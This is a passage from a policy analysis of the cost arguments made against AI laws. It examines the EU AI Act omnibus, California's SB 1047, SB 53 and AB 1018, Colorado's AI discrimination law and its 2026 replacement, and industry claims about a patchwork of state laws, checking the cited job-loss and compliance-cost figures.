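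Interviews like these can show what kinds of problems companies have, but not how common or expensive those problems are. Hacker and colleagues chose participants for their variety rather than at random. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, and Kilian had co-written the association's study behind the €600,000 figure. Even so, the researchers argued that simplification should mean clearer rules rather than weaker ones. They recommended postponing the high-risk duties and relying more on industry-specific laws, and the final omnibus partly adopted both recommendations.

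The civil society groups in the study warned against reopening the Act at all. They feared that simplification would weaken people's rights, especially where the authorities use AI to identify people by their faces or other physical features. According to Stan, digital rights groups still said after the omnibus passed that the wider campaign against red tape went too far. Because of the delay, people whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan before December 2027 will not have the protection of the high-risk duties, which the original Act would have applied from August 2026.

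Many businesses thought the campaign had achieved too little. According to Stan, Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and many of them found the campaign slow and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the lobby group BusinessEurope said efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of the negotiations. These complaints concerned all the omnibus laws, not just the one on AI.

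In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real", because the EU had gained time but kept demands on high-risk systems that had been excessive from the start. The extra time may also be short. According to the European Parliament, all but one of the standards for high-risk systems were still unfinished in October 2026. The standards bodies would have to publish the rest by December 2026 to give companies the 12 months that DIGITALEUROPE had asked for.

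## California's AI bills from SB 1047 to SB 53

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 warned that it would drive AI companies out of the state, but they never produced a figure like the €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a much narrower law, SB 53, a year later. State officials did publish cost figures in two other California disputes, both over automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending.

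### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 to reduce the risk that the most powerful AI models would cause a catastrophe. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned (further trained) such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations costing more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the calculation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation.

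No model had reached the bill's main computing-power threshold when the legislature began work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, noted that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

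Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

The largest fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model that just met the $100 million threshold, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

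### The Encina study and its 111,259 jobs

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. In August 2024 it publicised *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study by the consulting firm Encina Advisors, under the headline *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. The study predicts that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state.

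The consultants listed what California had to lose, including 111,259 jobs, $24.0 billion in wages and about $1.86 billion in state income tax. Those figures cover all research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences except nanotechnology and biotechnology. That category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also many laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. The consultants did not estimate what compliance would cost or how many companies would leave, and they conceded that the losses were difficult to quantify. Like the two million jobs in the vinyl chloride dispute, their figures describe the size of an industry rather than the effect of a rule on it.

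The study also miscalculates the growth in California's capital gains tax revenue over ten years. Revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion, an increase of 132 per cent, but the study gives the increase as 32 per cent. CalChamber repeated the wrong percentage.

Encina Advisors' main legal argument was that start-ups could not tell whether the bill covered them. The study quotes questions from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) about whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries or buying data. In June the bill already counted only computing power, which excluded both, but it was less clear about whether earlier training runs counted.

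Encina Advisors also warned that more start-ups would cross the threshold as computing power grew. But a model also had to meet the cost condition. If the price of computing halved, a $120 million training run would cost $60 million, and the bill would no longer cover a new model trained that way.

### Small developers and open models

Groups representing the largest technology companies opposed the bill from the start, while start-ups and their investors became vocal only later, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, sent lawmakers a letter listing more than 140 technology firms as signatories, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. a16z (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology.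 Another opposition letter, quoted by Geek News Central (2024), warned that even a small shift of start-ups to other states could hurt California's budget because it relied on capital gains tax.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) gives no cost for the bill either. It cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI will add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the economy. McKinsey estimated what the technology could add, and nobody had suggested that SB 1047 would prevent all of it. The Chamber also pointed out that nearly a third of California's small businesses used AI. The bill placed no duties on businesses for using AI, so it would have affected them only if their suppliers raised prices or withdrew products.

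Some of the complaints were accurate when opponents first made them but out of date by the time the bill reached the governor. The table compares the early June 2024 text with that final version.

| Complaint | Text in early June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must judge a model's dangers before it exists | Exemption for harmless models, which developers must claim before training | No exemption; tests come before release |
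| Open models would need a "kill switch" | Shutdown duty with unclear exceptions | Duty covers only copies the developer controls |
| Executives could go to prison | Yearly certificate under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no mention of perjury |
| Nobody can promise that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Firms that adapt large models need a cost threshold | No minimum cost for fine-tuning | Minimum of $10 million |

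Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a web page from another industry group, presents the perjury clause as a reason for developers to leave the state. Y Combinator wrote that developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. This claim exaggerated even the early text, because perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement.

Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill favoured large companies because it put heavier duties on developers of new models than on those who built on existing ones. But a start-up is more likely to adapt someone else's model than to spend $100 million training its own. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with claims that big AI companies wanted the bill to hold back rivals.

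The fear about open models was better founded, because anyone can download such a model and alter it. The first worry was that developers would have to build in a shutdown mechanism that worked on other people's computers, but the June amendments removed that problem. Responsibility for altered copies was a harder question. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the amount in the main threshold.

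Committee staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much further training. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. The company said its models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount. The final bill required only reasonable care. Read literally, it also stopped counting a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or less, although that may have been a drafting mistake.

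A company such as Meta might still have decided that releasing its largest models was not worth the legal risk. Small firms that relied on free models would then have lost out, even though the bill did not regulate them. This is the most plausible version of the claim about small firms, but neither Encina Advisors nor the US Chamber estimated how likely this outcome was.

### What supporters replied

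Committee staff wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and did not create "exorbitant costs for startups". They pointed to the $100 million threshold and argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what large developers already claimed to do. If so, the bill would have added much less than the total cost of compliance. But staff gave no figures either, and a legal duty with audits and fines costs a company more than a voluntary promise it can drop at any time.

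Wiener answered the investors in a letter titled *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". When U.S. House Democrats complained that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist, supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require developers to follow it and that the guidance had come out in July. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

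The August amendments changed some minds. Anthropic (2024) had asked for changes and received many of them. It told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the amendments added flexibility and clarity but still saw substantial problems. According to ThePrint, Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, and OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

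The amendments are better evidence of industry influence than the veto, because several match what companies and trade groups had asked for. They addressed objections about legal risk more than objections about the cost of paperwork. Lawmakers did not grant everything. For example, they kept the yearly audits and moved the first one up from 2028 to 2026, although developers would no longer have needed an auditor's certificate to release a model.

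### The veto message

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gives no estimate of compliance costs and does not mention start-ups, open models or companies leaving the state. The only cost he discusses is the cost of training a model, which the bill used to define whom it covered.

The argument about innovation takes up very little of the message. Newsom wrote that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and at the end he called for protection that did not unnecessarily thwart AI's promise. Near the start, he boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Encina Advisors' study had used the same number, which came from a Forbes list of promising private companies. Forbes had published the list in April, so Newsom could easily have found the number without the study.

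His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than their use. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law limited to large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for important decisions or with sensitive data. The first argument supports regulating more models, while the second supports regulating fewer uses.

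The second point exaggerates the burden, because a developer did not have to write a new safety plan for each ordinary use of a model. Supporters also thought it missed the bill's purpose. Astral Codex Ten argued that a law about how people use AI would not stop terrorists who adapted a general model to help them build a weapon, because they would not obey it. Another supporter, writing on the blog thezvi, summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it.

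Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely believed the bill should have covered smaller models. But CalChamber's coalition had complained in June that the bill regulated the technology rather than "its high-risk applications", which is close to Newsom's second point. In 2025 the coalition argued that small companies could build dangerous models, and said this had been its position on SB 1047. Newsom's message therefore matches part of the industry's case, but not the part about cost.

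Newsom may have had reasons he did not state. Astral Codex Ten, which relied partly on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, reported that the investor Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom, had apparently lobbied against the bill. That would explain how the industry's views reached the governor, but not which argument persuaded him. Public opinion is an unlikely explanation, since Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25 in a poll whose wording both sides had helped to write.

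### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. They recommended independent evaluation, reports of serious incidents and more openness about risks. Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report, which came out in June 2025. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

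The comparison below draws on *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill after its last major amendments.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of reasonable care | Developer sets its own standards, publishes them and follows them |
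| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protection includes contractors | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |

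Developers with lower revenue must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each frontier model, such as its intended uses. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Both bills included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

Committee staff wrote that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The changes included raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removing audits that would have started in 2030. This is unusually direct evidence that objections changed an AI law. The experts' report does not explain why the audits were removed, because the experts had favoured independent evaluation. But cost was only one of the concerns, as opponents also objected to vague definitions and to publishing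 information that might help criminals.

Anthropic gave SB 1047 conditional support but fully supported SB 53, explaining that the new bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic and several competitors already published most of the required documents, so it expected the law to make existing practice compulsory. It also argued that without such a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back safety work. Jan Leike had made much the same point about the alignment tax. Senator Scott Wiener's office similarly described the bill as a way to turn voluntary commitments into a level playing field.

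CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association moved from opposition to "oppose unless amended". They praised the amendments but called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive. That is the maximum fine, and it would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group remained opposed.

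CalChamber's coalition also complained that SB 53 exempted small developers from most duties. A year earlier, it had warned that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. Both complaints can be sincere, because a small company can build a dangerous model and still struggle to pay for compliance. But a legislature cannot fully satisfy both, and the coalition could have used either one against almost any threshold. The newer complaint had expert support, since Newsom's advisers had cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

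The first official reports on how SB 53 works are due from January 2027. California's Office of Emergency Services must then begin publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. These summaries don't have to cover what companies spend, so they may do little to settle the argument about cost.

### AB 1018 and the cost to the state itself

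AB 1018, a bill before the legislature in 2025, would have regulated automated systems that help make important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, credit and health care. Developers would have had to assess their systems every year and, from 2030, submit to independent audits. Organisations using the systems would have had to tell people about the systems and let them appeal decisions.

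State agencies use such systems too, so legislative staff asked what the bill would cost them. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes the answer: total costs "may be in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually". Will Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets.

Nearly all of that total seems to come from the courts, so if their estimate was wrong, the headline figure was too. Their costs were officially "unknown" but "likely in the hundreds of millions annually". The other figures that Rinehart quotes are far smaller. The University of California's hospitals expected to pay $42 million at first and about $24 million a year afterwards, the state's health department put its costs at no more than the low tens of millions a year, and the Department of Justice estimated $2.5 million or less.

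The agencies also had some of the same reasons as a private company to give high cost estimates, because they would have had to do the work. But some of their concerns were specific enough to be useful. The State Water Board warned that the definition of an automated decision system was so vague that it might include Excel workbooks. Lawmakers could lower the cost by rewriting that definition, without weakening the rules for hiring or lending software.

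The legislature did not pass AB 1018 in 2025. The estimate gave opponents an official number to quote, which they had lacked in the debate over SB 1047, but the timing alone does not show that the estimate stopped the bill.

### The privacy agency's rules

California's privacy agency published more detailed figures for its own rules on risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and automated decisions. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains how the agency's economists reached them. For risk assessments, they multiplied three numbers:

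first-year cost = businesses covered × hours per business × hourly wage

After talking to people in the industry, they assumed 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would have to do the work, so they calculated the total cost for a quarter, half and all of them, which came to $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. The official estimate of $207 million is the average of these three figures.

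Together, the rules would have cost about $3.4 billion in the first year, including $2.0 billion for cybersecurity audits and $835 million for the rules on automated decisions.

The agency later narrowed the rules, and its cost estimates fell. Under the formula, halving the number of businesses covered halves the estimated cost, so the lower estimate does not mean that the first one was inflated. Businesses that no longer have to comply save money, but their customers lose the protection. The original figures probably made the case for narrowing harder to resist, because the agency could not dismiss its own estimate as lobbying.

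### Asking language models what a rule will cost

Rinehart suspected the official figures were too low. To test them, he asked three AI models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a business would need. The table shows the results for risk assessments.

| Source | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 120 hours | 18–36 hours |
| Claude and Grok | 400–580 hours | 150–240 hours |
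| ChatGPT | 90–250 hours | 40–150 hours |

The 400 to 580 hours are three to five times the official 120, but they come from only two of the three models, and ChatGPT's range includes the official figure. For the automated decision rules, ChatGPT's first-year estimate of 80 to 300 hours was mostly below the official 240 to 360. In a third test, on a proposed federal reporting rule, the official figure was 333 hours, and the models' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140.

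The models' estimates are weak evidence because they weren't based on time sheets from people who had done the compliance work. A model asked to play a compliance officer produces a plausible answer based on its training data, which may include industry complaints about similar rules. Agreement between models adds little because their training data overlaps heavily. Rinehart called the estimates "heroic" and offered them as a rough check. Six months later, he wrote that the models had usually come close to the official figures for the first year.

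The models' estimates of the work agreed more for later years, when all three were higher than the officials' estimate. The higher estimates could be right, since officials badly underestimated the yearly paperwork under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But only records from businesses covered by the rules could confirm this.

Rinehart's ten-year totals are also about ten times too high. He puts the official cost of risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, after discounting future costs to their present value. The agency expected $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year:

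$207 million + 9 × $62 million = $765 million

Discounting can only make that smaller. The same problem affects the totals based on the models' answers. Rinehart reports totals of up to $74 billion for Claude and Grok, but even the highest number of hours, applied to all 52,326 businesses, comes to about $8 billion.

His later estimates for AB 1018, which range from $620,000 to $8.3 million per company over ten years, may contain the same mistake. The highest first-year cost he reports is $132,000, so a ten-year total of $8.3 million would require an average of about $900,000 in each later year. He multiplied these totals by the number of businesses in each industry and estimated a cost to the economy of billions to low trillions of dollars, even if only 5 per cent of businesses had to comply. He warned that these figures were sure to be higher than the real effect.

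Rinehart used the same method on New York's RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, requires large developers to write safety plans and report incidents. The models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $250 an hour, the highest average wage in any of the models' estimates for AB 1018, the upper figure comes to about $700,000, or 0.14 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's full duties begin. This estimate excludes legal risk and product delays, but it suggests that paperwork was a minor expense for the companies SB 53 mainly regulates.

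## Colorado's AI law and the campaign to override state laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in decisions about people's jobs, loans and housing, the same subject as California's AB 1018. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls it the first American law to impose broad duties on both the developers and the users of high-risk AI. The legislature delayed the law and then replaced it before those duties began, so nobody ever measured what it cost. Business groups instead used forecasts, first to oppose the law and later to argue that Congress should override state AI laws in general.

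### Duties and delay

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It applied to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a mortgage, a job interview or a university place. It required developers and "deployers", the organisations that use such systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability.

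The law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps. Developers had to tell deployers what data they had used to train a system, its known limits and how they had tested it for discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess their systems every year and after changes. They also had to tell people that AI was involved, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal to a human. The penalty was up to $20,000 for each violation, according to a cost analysis by the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

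The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had told Polis that the bill could prevent small businesses from using AI tools. Less than a month after signing it, Polis promised to change it. In a public letter (State of Colorado 2024), Polis, the attorney general and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the law, wrote that local businesses feared "prohibitively high costs", but gave no figures. They promised a narrower definition of AI, less work for small companies that merely use it, and enforcement after a problem arises rather than disclosure beforehand. There is such direct evidence for few other AI laws that a cost argument reached the officials responsible.

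In a December 2024 letter, unions, civil rights groups and consumer groups that supported the law asked lawmakers to strengthen it by letting consumers sue (Consumer Federation of America, 2024).

Rodriguez withdrew a first attempt at a compromise in 2025 because few of the groups involved supported it. Two rival bills failed that August, mainly over liability, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). One proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly liable, so a victim could recover full damages from either, even if the other was mostly at fault. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2025) said that no other state had such a system. Lawmakers then changed only the law's start date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The immediate cause of the delay was therefore the dispute over liability, not the cost of paperwork.

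### The 2026 replacement

In October 2025 Polis asked a group of business, education, labour and civil rights representatives to negotiate a new version of the law. The group agreed unanimously on a framework in March 2026. The resulting bill contained many of its recommendations, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), but gave companies 60 days to fix a violation instead of the 90 the group had proposed. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that the bill, Senate Bill 26-189, repealed and replaced the 2024 provisions. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and its main duties start on 1 January 2027.

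| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | New duty of reasonable care | Existing discrimination laws apply |
| Impact assessments | Every year and after changes | None |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, training data, limits, tests for discrimination | Uses, training data, limits, instructions for human review |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation and appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, human review |
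| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 60 days to fix a violation where possible, until 2030 |

The new law also exempts uses such as advertising, cybersecurity and spreadsheets that require human analysis, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. California's water board had worried about the same kind of spreadsheet when it estimated the cost of AB 1018.

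The sponsors justified the change partly by citing the burden on business. In the press release from the Colorado Senate Democrats, Rodriguez said the bill protected consumers "while not being onerous" for companies, and James Coleman, the Senate president, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with". Neither gave a cost figure. At the signing, Rodriguez called it a bill that "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with", according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026).

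The hearing record supports that description. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists no witness who opposed the bill outright. The Colorado Technology Association supported it, as did the ACLU of Colorado, a civil rights group that had signed the 2024 letter. The Colorado Chamber and Consumer Reports asked for amendments. Fox-Sowell's *Colorado releases new AI policy framework* reports that one lawmaker, Brianna Titone, had complained that no legislators took part in the negotiations and that many members of the group had agreed only "with caveats".

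The federal government also put pressure on Colorado. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 executive order. Elon Musk's company xAI later challenged the law in court on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026). The replacement bill left out the bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

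The order of events suggests that business complaints started the rewrite and federal pressure helped finish it. Colorado's leaders promised a narrower law 18 months before the executive order, and the working group agreed on its text about six weeks before the judge acted. The leaders' promises came 14 months before the best-known forecast of the law's cost, so the forecast can't have prompted them.

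### Where the 40,000 lost jobs came from

The Common Sense Institute (2025), a Colorado think tank, published that forecast on 20 August 2025, in the last days of the debate over delaying the law. *Unintended Costs* by Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) predicted that in 2030 the law would reduce employment in Colorado by roughly 40,000 jobs and economic output by nearly $7 billion. The predicted loss of GDP was smaller, at just over $4 billion, because GDP, unlike output, does not count a product again each time one business sells it to another.

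Young and colleagues used a commercial model of the state economy made by the firm REMI. In this model, higher costs make a state's businesses less competitive, so they lose sales to businesses elsewhere and cut jobs, which reduces local spending. The researchers had to supply the cost increase themselves, and they chose 1 per cent of all production costs in six industries: finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. Health care accounts for about a third of the predicted job losses.

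They said they chose the 1 per cent figure because data were scarce, because they considered it conservative, and to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. They did not calculate it from the law's duties. The model can estimate the effects of a 1 per cent rise in costs, but it provides no evidence that the law would raise them by that much.

One per cent is also more than it sounds, because it applies to spending on wages, rent and medicines as well as software. A clinic that spends $10 million a year would have to spend $100,000 a year on compliance. One per cent might be realistic for a small lender that uses AI for every loan, but hardly for a clinic with one AI tool.

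The study contains a second estimate that is closer to the actual work. Young and colleagues assumed that complying with the rules on hiring and managing staff would add 5 to 10 per cent to employers' spending on human resources technology, or $49.7 million to $99.4 million across the state. When they put the higher figure into the model, it predicted 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030. If job losses rise in proportion to costs, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies a much larger bill:

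$99.4 million × (40,000 ÷ 1,480) = about $2.7 billion a year

This is 27 times the study's highest estimate for human resources. Some gap is reasonable, because the law also covered loans, insurance and medical decisions. But the study has no calculation showing that those uses would cost another $2.6 billion. By the same reasoning, a 0.1 per cent cost increase would eliminate about 4,000 jobs rather than 40,000.

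Young and colleagues made a separate forecast for companies that develop AI. They based it on an early version of Jia and colleagues' study of venture capital after the GDPR, and assumed that Colorado's law would have similar effects.

| Assumption | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17 per cent | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6 per cent | 764 |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40 per cent | 30,359 |

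The 39.6 per cent was a fall in the money European firms raised per deal. In the last row, the researchers apply nearly the same percentage to the growth of Colorado's whole technology sector, most of which doesn't depend on venture capital. That step makes the predicted loss 40 times larger. After the legislature had replaced the law, an opinion article in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), still cited a loss of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in GDP.

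Both forecasts leave out the law's benefits. Young and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't address its effect on consumers. At the 2026 hearing, a lawyer and veterinarian who had started looking for writing jobs at 60 said she hadn't gotten a single interview. A career coach had told her that AI programs were rejecting her for having too much experience. One case can't show how common such rejections are, but a forecast that assigns no value to preventing them makes the law look like a pure loss. Young and colleagues also made no deduction for checks that banks, insurers and hospitals already carried out.

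The Common Sense Institute describes its founders as business and community leaders and lists free enterprise among its principles. Its largest recorded funders are the Adolph Coors Foundation, with $1.4 million, and the Colorado Opportunity Foundation, with $948,000, according to Grantable's *Common Sense Institute*, which compiles tax filings. No AI developer is among the top 25 funders, but the filings cover grants from foundations and similar bodies, so they would not show a company's direct donation. The funding helps explain the institute's outlook, but its figure is weak because of the 1 per cent assumption.

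### From Colorado to the whole country

Crenshaw and Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce published two estimates in November 2025 under the heading "Quantifying the Patchwork's Economic Toll". They estimated that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs, and that a 1 per cent fall in productivity could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

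The Chamber ran a REMI model with different assumptions rather than scaling up the 40,000, which would have produced more than two million lost jobs because Colorado has less than 2 per cent of the US population. For the lower figure, it assumed that small businesses' investment in AI would slow by 0.17 per cent, but did not explain why. Even if small businesses invested $100 billion a year in AI, 0.17 per cent of that would be $170 million, or about $1,850 for each lost job. That is too little to employ a worker for a year, so the Chamber has probably misdescribed its assumption or left part of it out.

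The mistake in the larger figure is clearer. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects" a 1 per cent decline in productivity, but Young and colleagues were describing an assumption that the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, had used to estimate that AI regulation could cost Florida $38 billion. They noted that the estimate was "based solely" on this assumption, and that the decline meant productivity gains that never happened rather than an actual fall. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Florida has about 7 per cent of the US population, yet its predicted loss is 70 per cent of the Chamber's figure for the whole country, a very large gap even if the two estimates cover different periods.

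A state forecast is also a poor guide to a national one because some of the jobs that Colorado loses in the model move to states with looser rules. If every state had the same rules, those jobs couldn't move elsewhere in the country for looser ones. A national model can allow for this, but the Chamber doesn't explain in its article whether its version did.

The biggest problem is that Crenshaw and Richards estimated the effect of every state having the same law, whereas a patchwork means that states have different laws. If their figures were right, they would count just as much against a single federal law with Colorado's duties. The figures also don't measure how much companies would save by having one set of rules instead of fifty.

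### The patchwork argument

The patchwork argument is that differing state laws cost companies more than a single national rule would. It is the main argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google both argued for federal rather than state rules when the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan.

The strongest argument for overriding state laws holds even if no particular law is bad. An online company sells the same product in every state, so it has to pay a lawyer to check whether each new law's definitions cover that product, even when they don't. This fixed cost weighs most on small companies. A large state can also end up setting rules for people who never elected its lawmakers. Colorado's leaders accepted much of this in their 2024 letter, agreeing that a patchwork "poses significant challenges" and calling for a national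 framework.

How much a patchwork costs depends on how far the laws differ:

total work = work for one law × [1 + (number of laws − 1) × share that differs]

The number of state laws indicates little about the burden of complying with them unless one also knows how much they overlap. Suppose ten states pass laws that would each take a company 300 hours to comply with on its own. If the laws have nothing in common, the company needs 3,000 hours. If each law after the first adds only 20 per cent new work, it needs 300 × (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 840 hours. If the laws are identical, it needs 300.

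A count of bills is even less informative, because most bills never become law and a company has to comply only with those that do. Crenshaw and Richards stress that state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025, but they also mention that New Mexico and Virginia rejected proposals like Colorado's. Young and colleagues cite a privacy association's count of only four states with general AI laws. More than 40 states had laws on narrower subjects such as deepfakes, but many of those laws don't affect an ordinary business that uses AI.

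The four general laws also had different requirements. According to Young and colleagues, Utah's law required companies to disclose their use of AI, and the Texas law dealt with discrimination by state agencies' systems. A company can disclose its use of AI in Utah and assess its hiring software in Colorado without breaking either law. Colorado's 2026 version also moved closer to California's rules, and Arnold & Porter describe the exemptions in the two as similar.

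Trump made the clearest claim of a real conflict in his executive order, where he suggested that Colorado's law required companies to alter truthful AI outputs, which could violate federal rules against deceiving consumers. Government Technology reported that Colorado's laws contained no such language. A developer might still have adjusted a system's scores to reduce differences between groups, because the 2024 law covered unlawful "impact" as well as unequal treatment. But that was only one possible way to comply, and the 2026 law no longer contains the duty that might have encouraged it.

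Companies can often avoid the extra work by following the strictest law everywhere. Crenshaw and Richards say that national businesses already do, because they are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". If so, those businesses have one standard rather than fifty, and the complaint is that the standard is too strict. But one state may have the toughest rules on audits and another the toughest on notices, so a company has to combine them. Following the strictest rules also doesn't let a company choose how courts will divide the blame after something goes wrong, which is why Colorado's proposal on joint liability worried businesses so much.

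The Chamber's figures exaggerate how many small firms state laws affect. Crenshaw and Richards say that California's privacy rules will cost small businesses there nearly $16,000 a year, and that the 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere must absorb similar costs to operate in every market. They give the example of a local coffee shop, but it would almost certainly pay nothing, because California's privacy agency had counted only 52,326 businesses under its law. The Chamber's finding that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about conflicting laws is better evidence. It measures worry rather than spending, but a shop owner who wrongly believes that a law applies may still avoid AI.

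### Competition with China

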